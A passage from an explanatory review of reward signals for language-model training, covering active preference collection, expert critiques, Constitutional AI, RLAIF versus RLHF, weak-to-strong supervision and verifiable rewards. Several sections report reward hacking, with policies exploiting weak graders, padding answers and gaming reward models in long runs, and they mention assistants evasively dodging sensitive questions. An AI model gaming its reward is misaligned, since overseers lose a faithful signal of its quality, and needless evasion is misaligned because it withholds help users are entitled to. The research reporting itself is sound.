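2. The reward model estimates which answer in each pair a person would choose. It has 100 small additional networks that start from different random values, and each of them makes its own estimate. They tend to disagree where the reward model hasn't yet learned what people want.
3. For each request, the algorithm selects the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most, and asks for a human choice between those two answers.
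4. The choices update the reward model's main estimate and all 100 additional networks.
5. The updated reward model scores the policy's answers, and training makes the likely winners more probable and the likely losers less probable.
6. The new policy writes answers to the next 64 requests.

The third step looks for pairs of answers on which the networks disagree, not just pairs whose average estimate is near 50%. In one example, a user asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The initial reward model had most to learn from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral", and least from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Suppose half of the networks give "positive" a 90% chance of beating "Neutral" and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. For "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", every network might estimate 50%.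 The average is the same, but the variance is zero because every network rates the answers as equally good, so paying a person to choose between them would be a waste.

The fifth step includes a small correction to each answer's training signal, which is the answer's estimated chance of winning minus one half. A 60% chance gives +0.10 and a 40% chance gives −0.10. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a nudge of 0.02, the two signals become +0.12 and −0.08. Without the nudge, preventing the collapse would have required a lower learning rate.

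With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm did as well as ordinary RLHF with 200,000. At Lambert's minimum price of $1 per comparison, that saves at least $180,000. The team also extended curves fitted to its results and predicted that a million choices would do as well as a billion under ordinary RLHF, a thousandfold saving. Nobody has trained on a billion comparisons to check, and the experiment had only 200,000 training requests. For both claims to hold, each tenfold increase in choices under the new method would have to match about a 150-fold increase under the old one, far beyond the range of the experiment. A billion comparisons would also cost at least $1 billion, so the predicted saving is measured against a purchase that no developer is likely to make.

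The evidence for the tenfold saving also has weaknesses. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, simulated all the human choices and also judged the finished policies. Real people could be less consistent, or inconsistent in ways that confuse the 100 networks. The ordinary RLHF used for comparison relied only on choices between answers from the original policy, whereas companies such as Meta already collect new comparisons in stages. Updating the policy in stages did much better in the team's own tests, so a developer who already does this would save less. The researchers also deliberately left out some details that others would need to reproduce their results.

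The method would also change how developers work with raters. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. That would take six years if a vendor delivered one batch a week, or about 16 hours, not counting training time, if 64 raters were on standby and each took three minutes per choice. The algorithm greatly reduces human work, but raters must be available whenever a batch is ready, which Lambert's account of vendors suggests is difficult to arrange.

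Every policy in the study was based on the same 9-billion-parameter model, so the results show that a better method can reduce the need for feedback, not that larger models need less of it. The team cited Hou and colleagues as evidence that much more preference data brings only insignificant gains under current methods, but they overlooked the difference between adding requests and adding human judgements.

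### Learning from an expert's written comments

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested whether a developer would need far fewer expert judgements if each one came with a written critique. Unlike a choice between two answers, a critique can explain what was wrong with the rejected one. The paper focused on work that experts can judge well but too slowly to judge every output. Benton works at Anthropic, and Ye did the research through an Anthropic fellowship.

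In one task, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. The "expert" was a stronger Claude Opus model, which wrote detailed comments and gave a score out of 100. The grader used in training was a copy of the weaker model doing the task. The weaker model trained against this grader until the expert's scores stopped improving or for a set number of steps. The expert then commented on a sample of new work, and the researchers used the comments to improve the grader before repeating the cycle.

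As an upper limit, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. This raised the stories' scores by 39 points and the plans' by 18. They then measured how much of that improvement each cheaper method achieved. (Research on weak supervisors, covered in the next section, uses the same measure.)

| How the weak grader was improved | Stories | Experiment plans |
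|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% of the improvement | 39% |
| A rubric based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's comments and scores | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The rubric saved the most expert judgements but lost about two-thirds of the improvement. For the experiment plans, it did no better than leaving the weak grader unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more expert judgements. The rubric used about 3,000 expert judgements on stories, so 50 times as many would be 150,000. If a human expert spent half an hour on each story, judging them all would take 75,000 hours. The rubric would take 1,500 hours, while fine-tuning would take 3,750 hours to achieve 80% of the improvement and 25,000 to achieve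 all of it.

The written comments were important to this. In the story task, Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as in their most expensive version of fine-tuning. Each time they updated that grader, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 training steps. In another test, a grader that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that also saw the scores. An explained judgement therefore gives the grader much more to learn from than a score alone, although it takes longer to write.

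Unlike the Google DeepMind team, Ye and Benton found that choosing which outputs to send to the expert improved the weak grader no more than random selection did. They tried outputs on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and outputs on which it disagreed most with the expert. But their rubrics used only ten expert critiques at a time, and the difference between two rubrics written from the same critiques was larger than the average difference between selection methods. Choosing comparisons carefully may matter more when a reward model learns from thousands of them.

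The researchers in the rubric experiments used most of their expert judgements for checking. They needed only ten critiques to write a rubric, but they used 800 or more judgements to find out which rubrics agreed best with the expert, and about 100 more each time they checked whether training was still helping. Checking requires a different kind of minimum from the one in the scaling laws. A developer needs about 1,000 human judgements to estimate, to within 3 percentage points, how often a grader agrees with people, regardless of the grader's size. A larger model might learn what people want from ten examples, but developers would still need many more to check whether it had learned correctly.

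These results may not carry over to human feedback, because a language model that writes thousands of critiques in a consistent style is easier to imitate than a group of human experts who get tired and disagree. The study also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The stronger model did better with its own unaided grader and needed fewer judgements to get the full improvement, which fits the idea that better models need less feedback. But it was also tested on a different task with a different expert, so the comparison can't show that the model was the reason.

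### Fewer labels, harder work and a smaller share of the cost

The claim that larger models will need less human feedback can mean that a larger model needs fewer labels to learn the same task, that it needs fewer labels for the harder tasks people will give it, or that human feedback will make up a smaller share of its cost. One of these claims can be true while another is false, as could happen if a developer trained a small model to write short functions and then a large one to build whole programs.

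| | Small model, short functions | Large model, whole programs |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Time for each | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total human time | 5,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Pay per hour | $50 | $200 |
| Cost of human feedback | $250,000 | $2 million |
| Total cost of the model | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Human feedback's share | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The number of judgements falls by 90%, but the developer needs twice as much human time and pays eight times as much for it. Human feedback still becomes a much smaller share of total spending, because spending on everything else grows faster.

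The evidence is strongest that larger models need less human feedback for the same task. Stiennon and colleagues found that larger reward models needed fewer comparisons to predict people's choices, and the results for Python suggest the same. The reduction is unlikely to be a hundredfold on every task, since the Qwen team's results varied widely between tests and were weakest where people's tastes differ. The two studies from 2026 found that better methods can also reduce the number of labels needed without a larger model, at least when an AI model provides the labels in place of people.

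None of these experiments tested whether larger models need less feedback on harder work. Such a test would increase model size and task difficulty together, and count the hours experts spend judging as well as the number of judgements. The closest evidence, that larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model, is ambiguous. Hilton's concern about harder and more specialised tasks therefore still stands. A developer could also need fewer judgements per task but more in total, because its model does more kinds of work. If each task needs a tenth as many judgements but the model has 20 times as many tasks to learn, the total doubles.

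Whether human feedback becomes a smaller share of training costs depends mostly on how fast the rest of the budget grows. In the previous section's illustration, the same comparisons made up a far smaller share of the cost of a large training run than of a small one, even though sample efficiency did not improve. The share could therefore plausibly fall even if harder work makes human feedback more expensive, as long as its cost grows more slowly than spending on computing. The share would rise if developers needed many rounds of slow expert reviews for every new kind of work.

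Better sample efficiency also makes any judge more affordable. A company that needs 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000 can more easily afford people, but also the best available AI judge. The expensive expert in Ye and Benton's work was a language model, and their method got much more out of a few thousand of its judgements.

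## Whether AI judges and weaker supervisors train as good a model

At the prices given earlier, 20,000 comparisons cost at least $20,000 from people and under $200 from an AI judge. The saving is worthwhile only if both sets of labels produce equally good models, which is the second premise of the argument from competition. Anthropic ran an early test in 2022, when it had an AI judge do half of the labeling and people do the rest.

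### Constitutional AI in two stages

Anthropic had already used human judgements to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but the assistant often dodged sensitive questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept the human judgements of helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness. They started from an assistant trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone, so it would help with almost anything.

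The first stage produces examples of better behaviour:

1. The assistant answers a request designed to draw out something harmful, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers show it one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and it writes a criticism of its own answer.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. The researchers repeat this step and the previous one until they have four revisions.
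4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, together with the assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

In the wifi example, the assistant first recommends an app. After one revision, it calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it.

The second stage is RLAIF. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request, and a feedback model estimates which one better fits a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If the feedback model gives the first answer a 70% chance of being better, the label is 0.7. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When they let the feedback model reason before choosing, its estimates were close to 0% or 100% for every pair and the model being trained learned to give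 extreme responses, so they limited the estimates to between 40% and 60%.

A reward model then learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of the labels. People also provided the ratings used to train the original assistant, wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests and all of the principles, and judged the finished models.

Those human judges found the new model more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the AI labels, because only the human labels were out of date. Anthropic's contractors had labelled harmlessness under older instructions, which probably led them to reward evasion. By the final tests, Anthropic was telling judges to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The ability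 to rewrite a principle and relabel everything without hiring anyone is a real advantage of AI feedback, but the result doesn't show that the AI was the better judge.

### People and an AI judge label the same pairs

Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google ran a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the 2023 study whose cost estimates appeared earlier, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, they used an existing set of human comparisons, with about 92,000 pairs for summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of conversation. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, gave the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the family. The baseline was the same small model after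 supervised fine-tuning only.

Human evaluators, who didn't know which model had written which answer, ranked the summaries and helpful replies. They rated the harmless replies one at a time, because many were equally safe.

| Result | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Beat the baseline 71% of the time | 63% | 88% rated harmless |
| Human feedback | Beat the baseline 73% of the time | 64% | 76% rated harmless |
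| AI feedback against human feedback | AI won 50% of the time | 52% | – |
| Baseline | – | – | 64% rated harmless |

Only the difference in harmlessness between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rates over the baseline fell but remained close, at 59% for AI feedback and 61% for human feedback. This is a good result for the AI judge because its labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

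The tie is surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting what people prefer. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted new human choices 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. The gap was wider for helpful replies, at 76.0% to 67.8%, yet the finished models still tied. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore does not reliably predict how good the resulting policy will be. Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test is to train the policy and have people judge it.

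Even a poor judge could train a better policy. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people's choices between summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, but a policy trained on the smaller model's labels beat the baseline 68% of the time. The win rate rose to 74% when the small model scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. For helpful replies, the judge and the untrained policy were the same model, and the trained policy beat the untrained one 66% of the time.

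Adding human labels to the AI labels didn't help. For summaries, a policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, and one trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time. The difference could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggested two combinations they hadn't tried. A developer could use AI feedback first and then collect human comparisons of the improved policy's answers, or buy many more AI labels than human ones.

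### What the tie leaves open

A person can compare two short summaries of a Reddit post in about a minute, without special knowledge. Reviewing a long program or a treatment plan is much harder, and the summary results are weak evidence of whether people or AI judges would do it better. The policies were also small by today's standards. With about 2,000 rated examples spread over all its comparisons, the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

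People also helped set up the AI judge. Lee and colleagues wrote several versions of its instructions and kept the version that produced the closest agreement with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. A developer starting a new task without human labels can't choose instructions this way. But the judge, PaLM 2, had been trained to follow instructions without any reinforcement learning, so its ability to judge summaries came from pretraining and from examples of instructions and answers, rather than from an earlier round of RLHF.

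Later surveys have stated the result more broadly. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write that AI feedback cuts the cost of labelling while "maintaining comparable performance", though they also call RLHF dominant for alignment. Lee and colleagues were more careful, recommending that trained human experts be treated as the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

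The 2026 experiments described earlier cover expert work and longer outputs, but they use a stronger AI model's judgement as the standard. Plesner's team did this for medical, legal and financial requests, and Ye and Benton did it for stories and research plans. If the stronger model has a blind spot that a doctor or an editor would notice, these experiments can't reveal it.

To test whether an AI judge trains as good a model as human specialists do, researchers could train two copies of a current model on the same expert task, one with specialists' judgements and one with an AI judge's. Other specialists would then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and take long enough to find hidden faults. The specialists would also have to be good at the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large preference dataset with people and AI together, warns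 that human annotators may not be experts in every kind of mathematics and programming problem. An ordinary contractor might well judge such problems worse than a good AI judge would.

### Why more labels cure noise but not bias

Lambert's rule that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias, helps explain when a tie like this should no longer hold. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers to label. In 900 of them, length is unrelated to quality, and in the other 100 the worse answer is longer because it is padded. Human raters choose correctly 70% of the time on every pair. An AI judge that is biased toward long answers is right 95% of the time on the 900 pairs but only 20% of the time on the 100. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right if all the mistakes were independent.

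| Labels per pair | People, all pairs | AI judge, 900 ordinary pairs | AI judge, 100 padded pairs | AI judge, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 84% | 99.9% | 6% | 90.5% |
| 25 | 98% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With one label per pair, the AI judge is much better. With 25, people are better, because their mistakes cancel out while the judge's mistakes on the padded pairs have become certain. The developer might not notice, since a judge that is right 90% of the time looks excellent. But a policy trained on its choices will learn that padding pays, and will start to produce more of exactly the kind of answer that the judge gets wrong. ("What happens when a weak signal is optimised hard" follows this further.)

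For 1,000 pairs, those 25 human labels per pair would cost $25,000 at $1 each, while one AI label per pair would cost about $10. In practice, a developer doesn't need 25 people to label each pair, because a reward model averages out some of the raters' random errors as it learns from many similar pairs. It will still learn the errors that an AI judge makes consistently.

A developer who knows about a bias can sometimes remove it. Lee and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, showed the judge each pair in both orders. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. Averaging the two verdicts largely cancels this preference and leaves a near tie, so the judge supplies less information but no longer pushes the policy in the wrong direction. This correction depends on knowing what to swap,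 so it can't be applied to a bias that nobody has noticed.

Human noise is also more complicated than in the example. Reward models usually assume that one person's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) questions how far real annotators meet this assumption and examines ways to pay them that encourage them to meet it. A rater who clicks without reading adds noise unrelated to anyone's preferences, while a group of raters with unusual tastes or misleading instructions adds bias, as Anthropic's contractors did when they rewarded evasion.

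Disagreement between people can even bias reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that when the training data mixed pairs reflecting opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn irrelevant features such as the format of the text. First writing down what kind of answer the user probably wanted improved the AI labels and made it possible to avoid training on contradictory preferences.

### Sending only some pairs to people

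In the example with padded answers, the cheapest good solution is to use both kinds of judge. The AI judge labels each of the 900 ordinary pairs once, for $9 in total, and 25 people label each of the 100 padded pairs, for $2,500. About 95% of the labels are right, at a tenth of the cost of having people label everything. The routing research that Lambert cites is based on this idea. Lee and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds of labels didn't help, but they pooled the labels without sending each pair to the judge that was better at it. Constitutional AI used a simple form of routing, in which people judged helpfulness and a model judged harmlessness.

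Routing works only if the developer can tell which pairs the AI judge will get wrong. A natural method is to send people the pairs where the judge's confidence is low or its choice changes when the order of the answers is reversed. This catches random errors, but a judge biased toward padding will choose the padded answer confidently in both orders, so the method misses errors caused by bias.

Human feedback may also help least on the pairs the judge is least sure about. *Skywork-Reward-V2* repeatedly found pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained annotators couldn't confidently say which answer was better. If many of the judge's uncertain pairs are like that, a developer who sends them to people is paying the highest price for uninformative labels.

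A random check is better at finding bias. Suppose the developer has 25 people label each of 100 pairs drawn at random from the 1,000, again for $2,500. The AI judge will have got about 12 or 13 of them wrong, about eight of those by choosing a padded answer over a shorter, better one. Anyone who reads the mistakes should see the pattern. The developer can then tell the judge to ignore length, or send all pairs like these to people. Finding a rarer bias would take a larger check, as with the rare faults discussed earlier.

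### Whether a strong model can outgrow a weak supervisor

PaLM 2 Extra-Small was a bad judge but still trained a decent policy, so a capable model may be able to learn what its supervisor meant without copying its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were interested in a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. No such systems were available to test, so they had small models supervise large ones.

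Each experiment has three steps. The researchers train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, which produces labels with mistakes in them. They fine-tune a large model on those labels. Then they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. The result is a number called the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

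If the small supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large student trained on its labels 70% of the time, and the large model trained on correct labels 80% of the time, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 missing points, or 50%. A student that only copies its supervisor recovers nothing. (Ye and Benton's percentages measured the same thing.)

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The student nearly always did better than its supervisor, but the margin varied widely.

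| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors; over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
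| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training the student on the text of the answers first: 10 to 20 points more |

The last row matters most for reward signals, because it uses the data that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models on. The "correct" labels in that row were human preferences, and the supervisor was a small model that had learned to imitate them. Replacing the human labels with the small model's would have lost about 90% of what the human labels could add. The researchers expected ordinary RLHF to scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, since people would then be the weak supervisors.

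This result is old, and its supervisors were very weak. Some were roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and current AI judges are far better. The researchers also didn't use their reward models to train a policy, and Lee and colleagues found that less accurate reward models can produce equally good policies.

When weak supervision succeeds, it is probably because a large model already knows a good deal from pretraining about what makes code correct or a sentence cheerful, so the labels only have to show it what is wanted. Scattered mistakes in the labels do little harm because they don't fit any simple idea, but the student can learn a consistent mistake as if it were the task. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of the supervisor's errors, agreeing with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the gap between the models was large, students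 often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted those errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more points of the gap on the language questions and 5 on chat preferences, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is encouraging. The researchers gave two reasons why real human supervision could work less well. Pretraining on human text makes a model very good at predicting what people will say, so human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. The large models had also probably seen people perform tasks like these during pretraining, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work.

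A theoretical paper from 2025, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reaches similar conclusions. In its analysis of classification, the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated (right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%), and the student mustn't train too long on the supervisor's labels. For a different kind of prediction, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The choice of supervisor still matters in both cases.

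### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Burns and colleagues trained their student models to reproduce labels. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn much more from weak data when it is trained on the contrast between two answers. They train a stronger model to prefer a weak model's answer over one from an even weaker model. Both answers can be worse than what the stronger model would have written, because it learns from the difference (the delta) between them.

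The first experiment used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. A small Llama model used an average of 5.9. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but the pairs included no upper limit.

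Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI. The original developers had gathered answers from strong models with up to about 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same partly trained model, with 8 billion parameters, and used the same requests. They took the preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as capable overall as the model they were training, and the rejected answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They assumed that the larger model had written the better answer in each pair, so no human or AI judged the answers.

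| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, with GPT-4o choosing | 62.9 |
| The original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The cheapest possible judge, a rule that chose between answers based on model size, did as well as GPT-4o. The two judges chose the same answer 80.5% of the time. A similar experiment with OLMo 2, another open model, also matched the original recipe's results.

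The method's gains grew with the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers, but levelled off once that difference reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The preferred answers also couldn't be too bad, which may be why those from Qwen 1.5B helped less than expected from the size of the difference. Training the model to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made the model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because even the rejected answers were much better than the model's own, so training pushed it away from good behaviour.

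They also prove, for a much simpler kind of model, that two bad teachers can help a good student. We can represent each model and the truth as arrows of length 1. A model's accuracy is then the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the truth, so a perfect model scores 1. If the student scores 0.8, the better teacher 0.5 and the worse teacher 0.3, imitating either teacher would make the student less accurate. But moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one means following the difference between their arrows, which has a component of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the direction of the truth.

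The difference also has a sideways part, made up of the teachers' errors. Training helps as long as

(better teacher − worse teacher) × (1 − student²) > student × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the sideways part points in the same direction as the student's own errors. In this example the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the overlap has to stay below 0.09. For a student that scores 0.95, it has to stay below about 0.02. When a model has a great many parameters, unrelated errors hardly overlap at all, so most pairs of teachers will do. The proof is less reassuring about errors that student and teachers share, which models trained on similar text might well have. The better the student already is, the less of this it can tolerate.

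The Tülu result is less of a threat to human feedback than it looks, because the size rule replaced GPT-4o as the judge, not people. The starting model had already learned from answers written by people and by stronger models. The benchmarks cover areas such as knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, where a larger model's answer is usually better, and people didn't read the finished model's answers. The size rule also can't teach anything on which the two models agree. If both small models fixed the online shop's crash by giving unreviewed products zero stars, comparing their answers wouldn't show that this was wrong. A careful person choosing between those answers couldn't point out the mistake either, unless the developer also let them write a comment.

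## How far rewards checked by programs and rubrics reach

Geng and colleagues' size rule supplied a useful reward without anyone reading the answers. When a task has a right answer, a program that checks each response costs little more to run and rewards something closer to what the developer wants. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced DeepSeek's reasoning models, tested how much a model could learn from such checks alone.

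### Training on rules alone

DeepSeek began with a pretrained model and skipped supervised fine-tuning, because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would keep the model from finding better methods. Silver and Sutton make much the same argument about human judgements. Each step in training the resulting model, R1-Zero, went like this:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
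2. A program gives an attempt an accuracy reward if its final answer matches the known one, or if its code passes the tests. It adds a format reward if the attempt puts its reasoning between the required tags.
3. GRPO normalises the rewards within each group, as described earlier, to give each attempt an advantage.
4. An update makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A limit called clipping keeps an update from changing the probability of any word too much.

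Suppose each reward is worth one point, and of 16 attempts at a question, five are correct and two lack the tags. The average reward is then 1.19 and the standard deviation is 0.53.

| Attempts | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.54 |
| 1 correct, without tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.36 |
| 10 wrong, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.36 |
| 1 wrong, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.25 |

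Training discourages the correct attempt without tags and a wrong attempt with tags equally. The check is exact, but the developer still decides what to check and how many points each check is worth.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Paying people to judge those attempts would have cost more than $5 million at Lambert's minimum price of $1 per judgement, and the longest attempts ran to tens of thousands of words. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models here because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

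DeepSeek had to choose questions that its checker could grade. It used 26,000 mathematics questions but left out proofs, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing its proofs in a formal language. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because the tests took too long to run. This has since become less of an obstacle, and *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as a standard stage in training coding agents. More kinds of work can therefore be made checkable, though each takes engineering.

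A reward that checks only the final answer doesn't constrain the reasoning. The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Even readable reasoning can have little effect on the answer. In experiments with small Qwen and Llama models, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers didn't reliably make the written reasoning easier to verify or increase its effect on the answer.

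### Why DeepSeek brought reward models back

R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, followed by fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of which were unrelated to reasoning.

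The last stage of reinforcement learning still used rules to score answers to checkable questions, but added two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The helpfulness model learned from AI feedback on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek's own V3 model, rather than people, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek discarded pairs whose scores differed only slightly.

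The table shows percentage scores on the 2024 AIME, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In the last two tests, an AI judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, trained with rules alone | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on readable reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning with rules | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
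| R1 after the larger round of fine-tuning | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, but under two points on AIME. DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Those 400 steps probably produced much of the improvement on open-ended requests, but the stage mixed several rewards, and an AI judge whose preferences resemble V3's would favour a model trained on V3's choices.

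R1's training also used human feedback outside its reward signals. Annotators checked a model's rewritten reasoning, and DeepSeek trained on what passed. This counts as human feedback because the annotators were judging outputs, even though their judgments were never turned into scores. DeepSeek concluded that the key to reasoning was hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. It added that reliable rewards are difficult to construct for tasks such as writing.

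### Rewards that carry no information

R1-Zero's success suggests that a model learns from being told which answers are correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by making the reward worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only what earned a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

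| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct answers did, which would seriously threaten sellers of human judgement if it held generally. But rewards other than correct answers usually failed on other model families. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct answers, and random and incorrect rewards left Llama models flat or made them worse. Correct answers were also clearly better for Qwen on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the model. The other rewards changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5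 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training, raising its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 21.6 points, because that model lacked the skill of solving problems this way.

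Rewarding wrong answers may have helped because many were close to the right ones, so the reward still encouraged mostly sound work. The coin-toss reward is harder to explain, because it favours correct and incorrect attempts equally and its effects should cancel out on average.

### Four explanations for the coin toss

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. Suppose clipping stops an update once a word's probability has risen or fallen by a fifth. For a word with a probability of 90%, the limits are 108%, which is impossible to reach, and 72%. Random rewards can therefore keep raising the word's probability, but random penalties stop lowering it once it falls below 72%. For a word with a probability of 10%, the limits are 12% and 8%, and either can stop an update. Over many updates, this favours what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen's mathematics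 models is writing code. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady gains disappeared and results varied randomly between runs.

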